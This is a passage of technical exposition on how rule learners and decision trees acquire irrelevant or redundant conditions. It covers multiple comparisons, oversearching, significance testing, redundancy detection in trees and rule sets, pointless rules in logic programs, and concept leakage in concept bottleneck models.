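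A tree also runs out of informative inputs as it gets deeper. At the root of the squares-and-circles tree, colour is right 95% of the time, so the tree splits on it rather than on a random input that is right 55% of the time. Once the tree has used both colour and detected shape, only uninformative inputs are left, and any further split has to use one of them.

### The best of many scores

*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) uses the term "multiple comparison procedure" for scoring several items and selecting the one with the highest score. Even when each score is an unbiased estimate, the highest can be far too optimistic. With 20 training examples, an input generated by coin flips has an expected training accuracy of 50%, but the best of 1,000 such inputs typically scores 85%.

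Jensen and Cohen attribute three known faults of learning algorithms to this mechanism. The first is overfitting, where a learner adds a condition because the best of many candidates seems to improve the rule. The second is choosing the wrong input to split on, which happens when some inputs offer more candidate splits than others. The third is oversearching, where a wider search finds a worse rule because it makes more comparisons.

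Rule learners often try to correct the optimism by adjusting the scores of rules that cover few examples. A common adjustment is the m-estimate, which adds m imaginary examples with the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. With m = 20 and equally common labels, a rule that is right on all ten examples it covers scores (10 + 10)/30, or 0.67. A rule that is right on 80 out of 100 scores (80 + 10)/120, or 0.75, so the learner ranks it higher. But the m-estimate doesn't depend on how many rules were compared, so a rule gets the same score whether it was the only candidate or the best of a million. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* shows that the m-estimate only partly solves the problem and proposes a correction that takes the number of comparisons into account.

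### When a wider search gives worse rules

Like tree learners, most rule learners are greedy, so they can miss good rules whose conditions are only useful together. Beam search keeps several partial rules at each step instead of one, and exhaustive search considers every possible rule. These wider searches can find rules that greedy search misses, but Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that they lowered accuracy on new data in many of the real-world domains they tried. Their remedy, layered search, starts greedily and widens the search in steps until a stopping criterion is met. It was often more accurate than either greedy search or a moderately wide beam.

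Quinlan and Cameron-Jones used only one measure of rule quality. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) tried nine, using beam searches of various widths and an exhaustive search on 22 small and medium-sized datasets. Wider search helped when the measure was precision (the share of covered examples that the rule gets right) or the odds ratio, but hurt with some more complex measures.

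However, the measures that gained from search were not the best overall. With the odds ratio, average accuracy stayed between 77% and 79% at every beam width. With the relative cost measure, which weighs the share of positive examples covered against the share of negative ones, accuracy fell as the search widened but stayed between 80% and 82%. According to Janssen and Fürnkranz, common measures mix how good a rule is now with how good it could become with more conditions. Greedy search needs to estimate this potential, but exhaustive search doesn't, because it examines the longer rules anyway.

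Janssen and Fürnkranz also counted conditions in a simpler experiment, where the learner could use only one rule per class plus a default. When rules were scored by precision, greedy search reached an accuracy of 64.67% with 6.82 conditions on average, and exhaustive search reached 68.55% with 9.59. They also tried weighted relative accuracy, which subtracts the share of negative examples a rule covers from the share of positive ones. With this measure, exhaustive search reached a slightly higher accuracy, 68.81%, with only 3.5 conditions, about a third as many. Precision favours conditions that narrow a rule to a few examples it gets right. Such a rule scores low on weighted relative accuracy, because a rule that covers only ten of 500 positive examples can score at most 0.02.

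### Inputs with many values

Every patient has a different patient number. If a tree splits on this number with one branch per value, each branch has a single example and the remaining entropy is zero. The split therefore has the largest possible information gain, although it is useless for new patients.

Less extreme inputs have the same advantage on a smaller scale. For an input with k values that is unrelated to a two-class label, the average information gain on n examples is roughly (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With 100 examples, this is 0.007 bits for an input with two values and 0.065 bits for one with ten, so the learner will usually choose the ten-valued input even though neither carries any information about the label. CART makes only two-way splits but is still biased, because it can divide ten unordered values into two groups in 511 ways and two values in only one. A numeric input with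 100 different values has 99 possible thresholds.

Conditional inference trees address this by choosing an input before choosing how to split it. At each node, the learner tests every input for association with the label and calculates a p-value, the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated. It corrects the p-values for the number of inputs and stops if none is small enough. Otherwise, it takes the input with the smallest p-value and looks for the best way to split it. A gain of 0.065 bits on 100 examples has a p-value of about 0.003 for an input with two values but 0.44 for one with ten, so the ten-valued input loses its advantage.

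The drawback is that the learner misses some real patterns. When the label is the XOR of two coins, for example, neither coin alone predicts the label, so the learner will usually stop at the root.

### Testing a single condition

A rule can pass a test even if one of its conditions is useless. If "large" is irrelevant to the label, then on new data "if square and large, predict 1" is right as often, on the objects it covers, as "if square, predict 1". Testing the longer rule's accuracy therefore won't reveal the useless condition unless the result is compared with the shorter rule's. In 2007 work on significant patterns, Geoffrey Webb calls a rule productive if the predicted label is more common among the examples the rule covers than among those covered by any rule made by dropping one or more of its conditions.

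Adding a condition can raise a rule's accuracy on a sample by chance, so the improvement needs a statistical test. Suppose that "if square, predict 1" covers 20 objects, of which 15 have label 1. Ten of the 20 are large, and all ten have label 1, so adding "large" raises the rule's accuracy from 75% to 100%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a result if size is unrelated to the label among these 20 objects. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten are large, and 3,003 of them include only objects with label 1, so the p-value is 0.016.

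In general, let N be the number of examples the shorter rule covers, K the number of these with the predicted label, and n the number that also satisfy the added condition. If the condition is unrelated to the label, the probability that exactly a of these n examples have the predicted label is

P(a) = C(K, a) · C(N − K, n − a) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of N. The p-value is the sum of this for the observed a and all larger values.

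A p-value of 0.016 would be fairly good evidence if "large" had been the only candidate. But if the learner had tried 50 independent, meaningless conditions, each true of ten of the 20 objects, at least one would have done this well 56% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, so with 50 candidates the usual 0.05 becomes 0.001, and "large" fails. The count has to include every condition the learner could have chosen, not just those that ended up in the rule.

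This correction makes small leaves almost useless as evidence. With ten examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, so even a condition that separates the classes perfectly can't pass if there are more than 12 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a perfect condition needs at least 17 examples, and weaker ones need far more. If the learner considers all rules of up to three conditions drawn from 1,000, there are about 167 million candidates, but the minimum for a perfect rule rises only to 35 examples.

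A single threshold for all those rules penalizes the short ones, which are few but get the same correction as the long ones. In later work, Webb divided the 0.05 among rule lengths. If each of the three lengths gets a third, the threshold for a one-condition rule rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the threshold for a three-condition rule becomes only about three times stricter.

Randomisation testing, which Jensen and Cohen discuss along with Bonferroni correction and cross-validation, doesn't require a count of the candidates. It involves shuffling the labels many times, repeating the whole search each time and recording the best score to compare with the original. With ten examples and 1,000 coin-flip inputs, most of the shuffled datasets would also yield a perfect rule, so finding one in the original data would be no evidence of a real pattern. Unlike Bonferroni correction,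 randomisation testing doesn't become too strict when many candidates are nearly identical.

Another option is to search for rules in one part of the data and test them in the rest. If the search yields 20 rules, the correction covers 20 tests rather than 167 million, and the threshold is 0.0025. Both parts are smaller than the full dataset, though, and anyone who revises the rules after seeing the held-out results needs new data to test them again.

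Naik, Wu and colleagues filter rules in a similar way in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (2023). Their program generates up to 300,000 rules for a dataset. One rule, for example, gives the usual range of width-to-height ratios for cars in street images. The program calculates each range separately on training and held-out data and keeps the rule only if the two ranges largely agree. This removes rules whose ranges were accidents of the sample, but it doesn't test whether each condition in a rule is needed.

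None of these tests removes proxies. In the squares-and-circles data, "if red and square, predict 1" is productive, and with 1,000 objects "red" easily passes Fisher's test. But a classifier built from this rule is less accurate overall than one that uses colour alone, because it predicts 0 for red squares that the shape detector misses. "Productive" describes a rule on the examples it covers, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole model is accurate or that any condition has a causal role.

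### Accurate classifiers made mostly of irrelevant variables

These tests all rest on the assumption that irrelevant variables are worth keeping out. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) describes a setting in which keeping them out makes a classifier much worse. The setting has two equally likely classes and 100,000 yes-or-no variables, 1,000 of them relevant. Half of the relevant variables match the class with probability 0.6, and the other half match the opposite class with probability 0.6. The remaining 99,000 are coin flips. All the variables are independent given the class.

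The learner gets 100 training examples. It keeps every variable, or its negation, that matches the label on at least a chosen share of them, and then takes a majority vote. In three runs, the best accuracy came when an overwhelming majority of the variables in the vote were irrelevant, and it was above 90%. Models with less than 25% irrelevant variables did far worse. A calculation for the same setting shows why:

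| Matches required, out of 100 | Relevant variables kept | Irrelevant variables kept | Share irrelevant | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 870 | 36,500 | 98% | 18% |
| 60 | 540 | 5,600 | 91% | 8% |
| 65 | 180 | 350 | 66% | 6% |
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 24% | 19% |

A strict threshold keeps out nearly all the irrelevant variables, but it also loses most of the relevant ones, because 100 examples aren't enough to tell them apart. A looser threshold lets in hundreds of random votes, which largely cancel out, while the relevant votes lean the same way and add up. If each relevant variable is right with probability 1/2 + γ and the vote has n variables, k of them relevant, the probability of an error is at most

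exp(−2γ²k²/n).

The number of relevant variables is squared here, unlike the total, so doubling the relevant variables offsets a fourfold increase in the total.

Helmbold and Long also prove that this holds for every kind of classifier, not just votes. If on average at least a share λ of the variables in a learner's classifier are relevant, its error rate is at least λ/4 in a certain limit. For example, if half of the variables are relevant on average, the error rate is at least 12.5%, while the error of the inclusive vote goes to zero.

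In that limit, γ goes to zero, and the number of relevant variables grows while their share of the total shrinks. Under the theorem's formulas, the share falls so slowly that it reaches 1% only when γ is around 10⁻¹⁹⁵. Helmbold and Long chose these formulas for convenience in the proof and note that other values would work, but for datasets of realistic size the simulation is better evidence than the theorem.

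Both depend on the variables being independent. If many irrelevant variables were copies of each other, their votes wouldn't cancel and could outweigh those of the relevant ones. Helmbold and Long extend the error bound for voting to cases where each variable depends on a limited number of others, but the bound gets weaker as that number grows. They also cite a published cancer study in which the best classifier used well over 1,000 genes and only a few dozen training examples. This resembles their setting, but nobody knows how many of those genes are irrelevant.

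They conclude that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the variables it uses are relevant. The classifier in the third row of the table labels 94% of new examples correctly, but two-thirds of the variables it uses are irrelevant.

### How far this applies to short rules

The argument for including irrelevant variables depends on averaging over many variables, and a short rule uses only a few. If each relevant variable is right 60% of the time, the best classifier using three of them is a majority vote, which is right 64.8% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 40 relevant variables. If a rule with three conditions is 90% accurate on new data with balanced classes, at least one of its conditions must be much more informative than any variable in Helmbold and Long's setting.

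Irrelevant conditions also do more harm in a rule than in a vote. Adding a coin flip to a vote of 500 variables barely changes the result, but adding one to an "and" halves the number of examples the rule covers, and adding three leaves an eighth. Suppose the shape detector is perfect and half of all objects are large. "If square, predict 1, otherwise 0" is then always right, while "if square and large, predict 1, otherwise 0" is right 75% of the time. The extra condition lowers the accuracy of the whole model, but not the accuracy of the rule on the objects it covers.

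Models that combine many rules or concepts are closer to Helmbold and Long's case. An ensemble can average hundreds of weak rules, some of them fitted to noise, and a linear inference layer can combine many concepts, such as the 112 bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' models. The theorem doesn't apply directly to those attributes, because they are neither independent nor uniformly weak. Still, the more conditions a model averages over, the less a reader can infer about any one of them from the model's accuracy.

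## How tree splitting leaves unneeded conditions in rules

Proxies and chance matches get into a rule because they fit the training data. A decision tree also adds unneeded conditions to rules, because the rule for each leaf includes every test on the path from the root. A test that is useful for one leaf therefore appears in the rules for many others.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a small example from a textbook. The tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a message. It tests the message's length, then whether it starts a new thread, and then whether the user knows the author. Its four paths give these rules:

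| Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|
| long | skip |
| short, new thread | read |
| short, follow-up, known author | read |
| short, follow-up, unknown author | skip |

The rule for known authors doesn't need the condition "follow-up". Without it, the rule would also cover short messages from known authors that start a new thread, and the tree already predicts "read" for those. The rule for unknown authors doesn't need "short" either, because the tree predicts "skip" for every long message. So two of the nine conditions in the table are redundant.

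Ordinary pruning can't remove these unneeded conditions, because it replaces a whole branch of the tree with a leaf. When the author is unknown, the user reads new messages and skips follow-ups, so the tree needs the thread test. The test is redundant in only one of the rules that pass through it. To delete it there, one has to write the paths as separate rules and shorten each one.

### The sibling certificate

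In *Relevance-Aware Rule*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) turn this example into a general guarantee. (They are a different team from the Hong and colleagues who studied penalties on weights.) Suppose one side of a test leads directly to a leaf that predicts class c, and a deeper leaf on the other side also predicts c. The deeper leaf's rule doesn't need the condition from that test. An object that satisfies the rest of the rule reaches the deeper leaf if it meets the condition and the first leaf if it doesn't, and both leaves predict c.

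A rule may contain several conditions of this kind, and it is safe to delete them all at once. If an object that satisfies the remaining conditions leaves the original path, the first deleted test it fails sends it straight to a leaf that predicts c, so it never reaches the tests further down. Checking for such conditions requires only the structure of the tree, not the data.

The shortened rules no longer form a tree, because a short message from a known author that starts a new thread now satisfies two of them. But whenever two rules apply, both give the same prediction as the original tree.

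### Why inherited conditions can point the wrong way

Suppose the user has received 60 short messages and read 39 of them, or 65%. The user read 28 of the 30 that started a new thread (93%) and 11 of the 30 follow-ups (37%). One share is above 65% and the other is below it, and Hong and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever a two-way split changes the shares at all. If w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of examples that go to each side, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of a class on each side, the share before the split is

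p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The share of "read" examples before a split is a weighted average of the shares on its two sides. A split that makes "read" more common on one side therefore makes "skip" more common on the other.

Yet a leaf on the "skip" side can predict "read", as the leaf for known authors does. Its rule then contains a condition that makes its conclusion less likely. Someone who reads the rule "short, follow-up, known author: read" might think this user likes follow-ups, although the user is much less likely to read follow-ups than other messages.

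A greedy learner accepts such splits because it scores the average of the two sides. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a node has 70 examples of class 1 and 30 of class 0. A split sends 36 examples of class 1 and 4 of class 0 to one side, leaving 34 and 26 on the other. The average entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.78 bits, so the learner treats the split as an improvement. But entropy on the larger side rises to 0.99 bits, which means the test made those examples harder to classify, and every leaf on that side still inherits it.

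Hong and colleagues call a condition mismatched if it lowers the share of the class that the rule predicts. Mismatched conditions are good candidates for deletion, but some are necessary. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, A is 1 half the time, and B is 1 only 20% of the time, independently of A. After a split on A, 80% of the cases with A = 1 are in class 1, compared with 20% of the cases with A = 0. In the rule "if A = 0 and B = 1, predict 1", the condition on A is therefore mismatched, but deleting it would make the rule wrong whenever both inputs are 1.

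Deleting a redundant condition can also change a rule's reliability, which is the share of the examples it covers that have the predicted label. Suppose the user read 9 of 10 short follow-ups from known authors and all 10 short messages from known authors that started a thread. Deleting "follow-up" from the rule leaves the prediction as "read" but raises its reliability from 90% to 95% (19 of 20 messages). This matters if people use the tree to estimate probabilities as well as to predict classes.

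### Abductive explanations

The sibling certificate finds only some of the redundant conditions. To find the rest, one needs a definition of what is enough for a prediction. Let f be the model, v an input and S a set of the features that v lists. S is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A set S of features is sufficient for a prediction if, when the features in S keep their current values, the others can take any values without changing the prediction. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A prediction can have several abductive explanations of different sizes.

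The definition refers to a single input, so an explanation of a prediction for a 20-year-old would use "age = 20". Izza and colleagues adapt it to paths by replacing xᵢ = vᵢ with the path's conditions on that feature, such as "age at most 25". A path is redundant if it tests more features than its explanation needs.

An explanation for a path can be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The algorithm starts with all the features on the path and checks one at a time whether each can be removed. A feature can be removed if every path that leads to a different class still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. One pass is enough, because a feature that couldn't be removed earlier doesn't become removable when the set gets smaller.

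Izza and colleagues apply this to a published tree that predicts the result of tic-tac-toe games from the final board. The tree has unneeded conditions even though it comes from OSDT, a program that searches for the best tree while penalising size. One of its paths tests five squares and predicts a win for X if X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners but not the centre, the top-left corner or the bottom-left corner. The first two conditions are enough, so the other three, or 60% of the rule, are unneeded. This is because each of the three paths to the other class requires that X not hold one of those two corners. Izza and colleagues also checked all eight combinations of the other three squares, and the prediction was the same each time.

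Another tree in the paper predicts whether somebody will reoffend. One of its rules predicts reoffending for people aged 25 or under who have two or three prior offences and no juvenile crimes. A clean juvenile record would be a strange reason to predict reoffending, and the rule works just as well without that condition. The condition is there only because the tree puts similar people with juvenile crimes in a separate leaf, which also predicts reoffending.

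The upper limit of three prior offences is unnecessary too, because the tree predicts reoffending for anyone with more. But the procedure keeps or removes all of a path's conditions on a feature together, so "at most three" stays because the rule needs "at least two prior offences". Izza and colleagues leave widening such ranges to future work. The sibling certificate deals with single conditions and would remove "at most three".

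### Redundancy that no tree can avoid

A better learning algorithm can't always prevent redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths that are arbitrarily longer than their explanations.

For example, suppose an alarm should sound if any of its n sensors is triggered. A tree has to check all n sensors before it can predict silence, so it needs at least n tests. A chain that checks the sensors one after another has exactly n tests and is therefore as small as possible. Its longest rule for sounding the alarm is "sensors 1 to n − 1 are quiet and sensor n is triggered", but the last condition is enough on its own. With 100 sensors, 99 of the 100 conditions in this rule are redundant.

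Trees leave unneeded conditions in rules because a tree sends each input down exactly one path, so its rules can't overlap. The natural rules for the alarm are "sensor 1 is triggered", "sensor 2 is triggered" and so on, which overlap when two sensors are triggered at once. The tree has to add conditions to prevent this overlap. Programs such as OSDT choose the best tree, but its rules still can't overlap.

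Izza and colleagues prove that a tree without redundancy exists only for a very restricted class of functions, those that short, non-overlapping rules can express. The label "A0 and A1, or B0 and B1" from the first section is outside this class because its two shortest rules both apply when all four inputs are 1. A tree that starts with A0 has a path with the conditions A0 = 0, B0 = 1 and B1 = 1, where the condition on A0 is redundant. The sibling certificate doesn't detect this redundancy because the other side of the A0 test is a branch with further tests instead of a leaf.

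Izza and colleagues found redundant paths almost everywhere they looked. They examined trees from several learning programs, including ones that search for optimal trees, as well as trees printed in textbooks and research papers. They give medicine as an example of where this matters, because an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decide the diagnosis.

### Two tests for a redundant condition

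Rules in a rule set can overlap, so they need a more general test. Siala and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The formula describes an object for which the condition would matter. If the solver finds that no such object can exist, the condition is redundant.

Their example has three rules that predict 1:

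- salary above 0, size not 140, age above 10, colour blue, weight above 80
- salary above 0, size 140
- salary above 0, weight above 90

The background facts include that people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or over.

A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its own rule already implies it. A solver can test "age above 10", the redundant condition from the first section, by searching for a person who satisfies the other four conditions of the long rule but is 10 or younger. The background facts exclude such a person, so the formula has no solution.

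A condition is globally redundant if every case it excludes from its rule is covered by another rule with the same prediction. Testing "size not 140" means looking for somebody who satisfies the rest of the long rule, has size 140, and is not covered by any other rule that predicts 1. Anybody with a salary and size 140 satisfies the second rule in the list, so again there is no solution. The condition can therefore be removed, which shortens the long rule to "salary above 0, colour blue, weight above 80".

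In symbols, let B be the background facts, L the conditions of the rule, l the condition under test, and L₁, …, L_z the conditions of the other rules with the same prediction. The condition l is locally redundant if no object satisfies

B ∧ (L without l) ∧ ¬l,

and globally redundant if some object does satisfy this but none satisfies

B ∧ (L without l) ∧ ¬l ∧ ¬L₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬L_z.

Siala and colleagues prove that there are no other kinds of redundancy in this sense. In the message tree, "follow-up" is globally redundant in the rule for known authors because the rule for new threads compensates for its removal.

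If a rule requires a temperature above 38 °C and also above 100.4 °F, each condition is redundant given the other, but deleting both would change the rule. One therefore has to repeat the test after each deletion, and the order of deletion can affect the final set of rules.

The result also depends on the background facts. Without the fact about salaries, "age above 10" would count as necessary, because the solver would not rule out a ten-year-old with a salary. In their experiments, Siala and colleagues generated only facts about the values themselves, for example that a length of 17 is not above 30. Facts about the world would probably have exposed more redundant conditions.

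### How much redundancy common tools produce

Siala and colleagues ran both tests on models from four tools. Scikit-learn grows trees greedily, and Interpretable AI searches for optimal trees. Orange and Boomer learn rule sets. The table leaves out models whose analysis took more than an hour. The shares in the last two columns are averages over models with at least one redundant condition of that kind.

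| Tool | Models | Models with local redundancy | Models with global redundancy | Share of conditions locally redundant | Share of conditions globally redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn, classification | 175 | 123 | 175 | 7% | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 82 | 135 | 3% | 10% |
| Scikit-learn, regression | 20 | 20 | 0 | 18% | 0% |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 25 | 2 | 15% | under 1% |
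| Orange | 115 | 1 | 13 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Boomer | 164 | 6 | 20 | under 1% | under 1% |

Global redundancy requires two leaves with exactly the same prediction. Regression trees have almost none because their predictions are numbers, which rarely match.

For classification trees, these results support the claim that redundancy is everywhere. All the greedy trees and 76% of the optimal ones had at least one globally redundant condition. But there was less redundancy than the proof about arbitrarily long paths might suggest. On average, one condition in ten was globally redundant in the optimal trees that had any global redundancy.

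Siala and colleagues take the lower figures for Interpretable AI as a sign that optimal trees tend to reduce redundancy. But their comparison doesn't separate optimality from size, because the scikit-learn classification trees had 35 rules on average and the optimal ones 17, and the greedy learner could choose a greater depth. Another likely reason for the lower figures is that greedy learners often make a final split into two leaves with the same class, as in "if square and red, predict 1" and "if square and not red, predict 1". Both colour conditions are then globally redundant, and a learner that penalises leaves would avoid the split.

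Orange and Boomer build each rule separately, so their rules don't inherit conditions and have little redundancy. But the rules often contradict each other. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% in Orange's models and 99% in Boomer's can apply to the same object. For Boomer this is by design, because it adds up the contributions of many rules.

Unneeded conditions matter to anyone who reads a rule as the reason for a prediction. Siala and colleagues prove that, when each condition fixes a feature's value, a rule that applies gives an abductive explanation if the rule set has no contradictory rules and no redundant conditions. Classification trees usually contain redundant conditions, and the two rule learners usually produce sets with contradictory rules.

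### What different deletion methods do to a tree

Deleting conditions from a tree's rules can create the same contradictions. Hong and colleagues compared four deletion methods on eight datasets. For each dataset, they used 30 divisions into training and test data, with trees up to six tests deep from CART and from Interpretable AI. The first figure in each cell is for CART:

| Method | Rules shortened | Conditions removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Test cases where rules contradict each other |
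|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling certificate | 30% / 33% | 9% / 8% | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% |
| Exact path test of Izza and colleagues | 40% / 33% | 11% / 8% | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% |
| Mismatched conditions, with a tolerance | 71% / 73% | 27% / 27% | +0.6 / +0.5 | 2% / 3% |
| Quinlan's 1987 pruning | 98% / 96% | 64% / 62% | +1.0 / +0.8 | 55% / 51% |

The sibling certificate and the exact path test leave every prediction unchanged, as proved, but remove only about a tenth of all conditions. On a back-pain dataset with optimal trees, the certificate shortened 37% of the rules and the exact test 31%, although one would expect the exact test to shorten every rule that the certificate does. This is probably because, as in the reoffending example, the exact test removes either all of a feature's conditions or none of them.

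In 1987, Ross Quinlan, who later developed C4.5, proposed a method that turns each path into a rule and drops conditions one at a time when the training data give no good evidence that they make the rule more accurate. Hong and colleagues' version uses Fisher's exact test, among other criteria, with a threshold of 0.01. A leaf deep in a tree may have only a handful of examples, too few for even a useful condition to pass such a test, so the method removes most conditions.

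The contradictions arise because the method shortens each rule without regard to the others. If it dropped "short" from "short, new thread: read", a long message that starts a thread would satisfy both the shortened rule and "long: skip". The share of test cases with such a contradiction ranged from about 10% on some datasets to 100% on a heart-disease dataset. Hong and colleagues resolved contradictions by giving priority to the rule with the higher reliability on the training data, then to the one that covered more examples.

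With this ranking, average accuracy rose slightly, but the rules' predictions changed more than their accuracy did. On the German credit data with optimal trees, accuracy rose by one percentage point, while the share of one class that the rules correctly identified changed by an average of 31 points, so the shortened rules were in effect a different classifier. Quinlan's later program, C4.5rules, also selects a subset of the rules and orders them, steps that the comparison doesn't include.

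Hong and colleagues propose the method in the third row of the table as a complement to the sibling certificate. It shortens rules more but doesn't guarantee the same predictions. It considers only mismatched conditions and deletes one if the rule's reliability on the training data rises or falls by no more than a chosen tolerance. Increases are limited too because they can hide uncertainty about some of the objects. For the coloured shapes, with a detector that is wrong on 2% of objects, the rule "if square and not red, predict 1" is right 72% of the time. Deleting "not red" raises this to 98%, but only because the rule now covers the red squares as well. Predictions for squares that aren't red are as uncertain as before, and the rule's reliability no longer shows this.

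For each dataset, Hong and colleagues tried tolerances from 0 to 0.20 and chose the one that removed the most conditions without lowering average accuracy or causing contradictions in more than 5% of cases. The method's figures are therefore partly a result of this selection, and the small accuracy gains and low rate of contradictions may not hold for a tolerance chosen in advance.

### Pointless rules in logic programs

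Learners of logic programs don't grow trees, but they search through enormous numbers of candidate rules, many of which contain useless conditions. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, try to recognise these during the search. In their introductory example, the learner has to find a property that 5 and 7 have and 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 lack. One correct answer is

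f(A) :- odd(A), int(A), gt(A,3), lt(A,8).

This defines f as true of any A that is odd, an integer, greater than 3 and less than 8. Every odd number is an integer, so the condition int(A) is redundant. Cropper and Cerna call such a rule reducible. Siala and colleagues would call the condition locally redundant, although here the background facts can describe relations. For example, if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, the condition that A is greater than C is redundant.

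Finding a reducible rule is most useful if the learner can also skip every longer rule that contains it, but this isn't always safe. The conditions "X is a member of list L" and "Y is a member of list L" are equivalent as long as nothing else mentions X or Y, so one of them is redundant. If the learner adds "X is greater than Y", the rule requires two different members and needs both conditions. Cropper and Cerna therefore skip the longer rules only if each variable in the redundant condition also appears elsewhere in the rule. The condition "A has length B" from the first section fails this requirement when B appears nowhere else. It is useless on its own, but the rule would need it if the learner added "B is greater than 3".

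They call their other kind of pointless rule indiscriminate. It contains a condition that excludes none of the negative examples that meet the rule's other conditions. Suppose the negative examples are 1, 2 and 3, and a rule requires A to be odd and less than 10. Deleting "less than 10" lets in no more negative examples and can't exclude a positive one, so the rule's training errors can't increase. Unlike the test for reducible rules, this test depends on the sample. If 11 should also be negative but isn't in the training data, the rule needs "less than 10" to exclude it.

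Cropper and Cerna built both checks into Popper, an existing learner, and called the result Reducer. On 449 tasks, including visual puzzles and the rules of games, Reducer was significantly faster than Popper on 96 and slower on 4. On those 96, it saved an average of 28 minutes, with runs limited to an hour. For one task about legal moves in a sliding-tile puzzle, Reducer finished in 12 seconds, while Popper hadn't finished after an hour. The checks took 2% of the learning time on average.

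Accuracy barely changed, rising significantly on six tasks and falling on five. This is expected because both systems look for the rules with the fewest training errors and, among those, the fewest conditions. A rule set with a pointless condition can never be the best by that standard, so Popper would also reject it if it had time to finish. The checks speed up the search but do little to change the final rules.

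### Irrelevant conditions that change predictions

The logical tests all check whether the model's predictions depend on a condition, not whether they should. If a tree splits eight training examples at a deep node by a coin flip and gives the two leaves different classes, the coin flip affects the predictions. The logical tests therefore won't flag it, though the significance tests in the previous section might.

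Proxies pass both kinds of test. In the coloured shapes example, when the shape detector is wrong on 10% of objects, the predictions follow colour, so the logical tests delete every condition on shape. The remaining rule, "if red, predict 1", has no redundancy, although painting an object red doesn't change its label.

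## How irrelevant information enters through learned concepts

A reader can see from the rule "if red, predict 1" that the model uses colour. In a concept-based model, the rule may be "if square, predict 1" even though the number the model computes for "square" depends on colour, size or an unnamed feature. The rule looks right, and a logical test finds no irrelevant condition to delete.

Unwanted information gets into concepts in three ways. A concept's probability can carry extra information about the label, which is called leakage. A concept detector can respond to something that accompanies the named property, such as the background. And if a model has enough concepts, even meaningless ones can together preserve most of the information in the input.

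### How 0.6 and 0.9 can signal different classes

Take 1,000 objects, half of them squares and half circles, with equal numbers of large and small ones in each group. The label is 1 only for large squares, but the model's only concept is "square". Someone who knew the true value of this concept and nothing else could label at most 75% of the objects correctly, because half the squares are large and half are small. Now suppose that training produces a detector with these outputs:

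| Object | Number | Probability of "square" | Rounded | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large square | 250 | 0.9 | present | 1 |
| small square | 250 | 0.6 | present | 0 |
| circle | 500 | 0.1 | absent | 0 |

The detector's rounded outputs are correct for every object. An inference layer that predicts 1 whenever the unrounded probability is above 0.75 also makes no errors, because the probability contains information about the object's size, even though the layer's only input is supposedly "square".

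Joint training favours this. The usual concept error for a square with probability p is −ln p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 0.51 for p = 0.6. Lowering the small squares to 0.6 therefore adds about 0.20 to the average concept error per square, but it reduces the label error per square from 0.69, the error of a fifty-fifty guess, to almost zero. This lowers the total error if λ, the weight on the concept error, is below about 3.4. With a larger λ, the detector can use a narrower gap, such as 0.90 and 0.85, which adds only 0.03 to the average concept error.

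Because of the leak, correcting a concept's value can also make the model less accurate. If a person replaces 0.6 with the true value of 1 for every small square, the model predicts 1 for all squares and its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical findings as a concept, and compared them with a model that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of the same finding. The table gives root mean square errors:

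| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Detector first, then inference layer on its outputs | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Stages trained separately on true concepts | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Jointly trained models did almost as well with one finding as with ten. The best single finding gave an error of 0.44, even though its true values were one of the two worst predictors of the grade, with an error of 0.80. The model must have used that finding to pass on other information about the grade.

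### Leakage without training on the label

Training a detector only on concepts does not reward it for storing the label, and Margeloiu and colleagues found little sign that theirs stored it. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that such detectors can leak information about the label. The researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained detectors for "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values carried no information. A second network then used the detectors' two probabilities to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

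This works because a detector's probability depends on how far an image lies from its learned boundary. Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the probabilities preserve part of the data's layout. The output for "is 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

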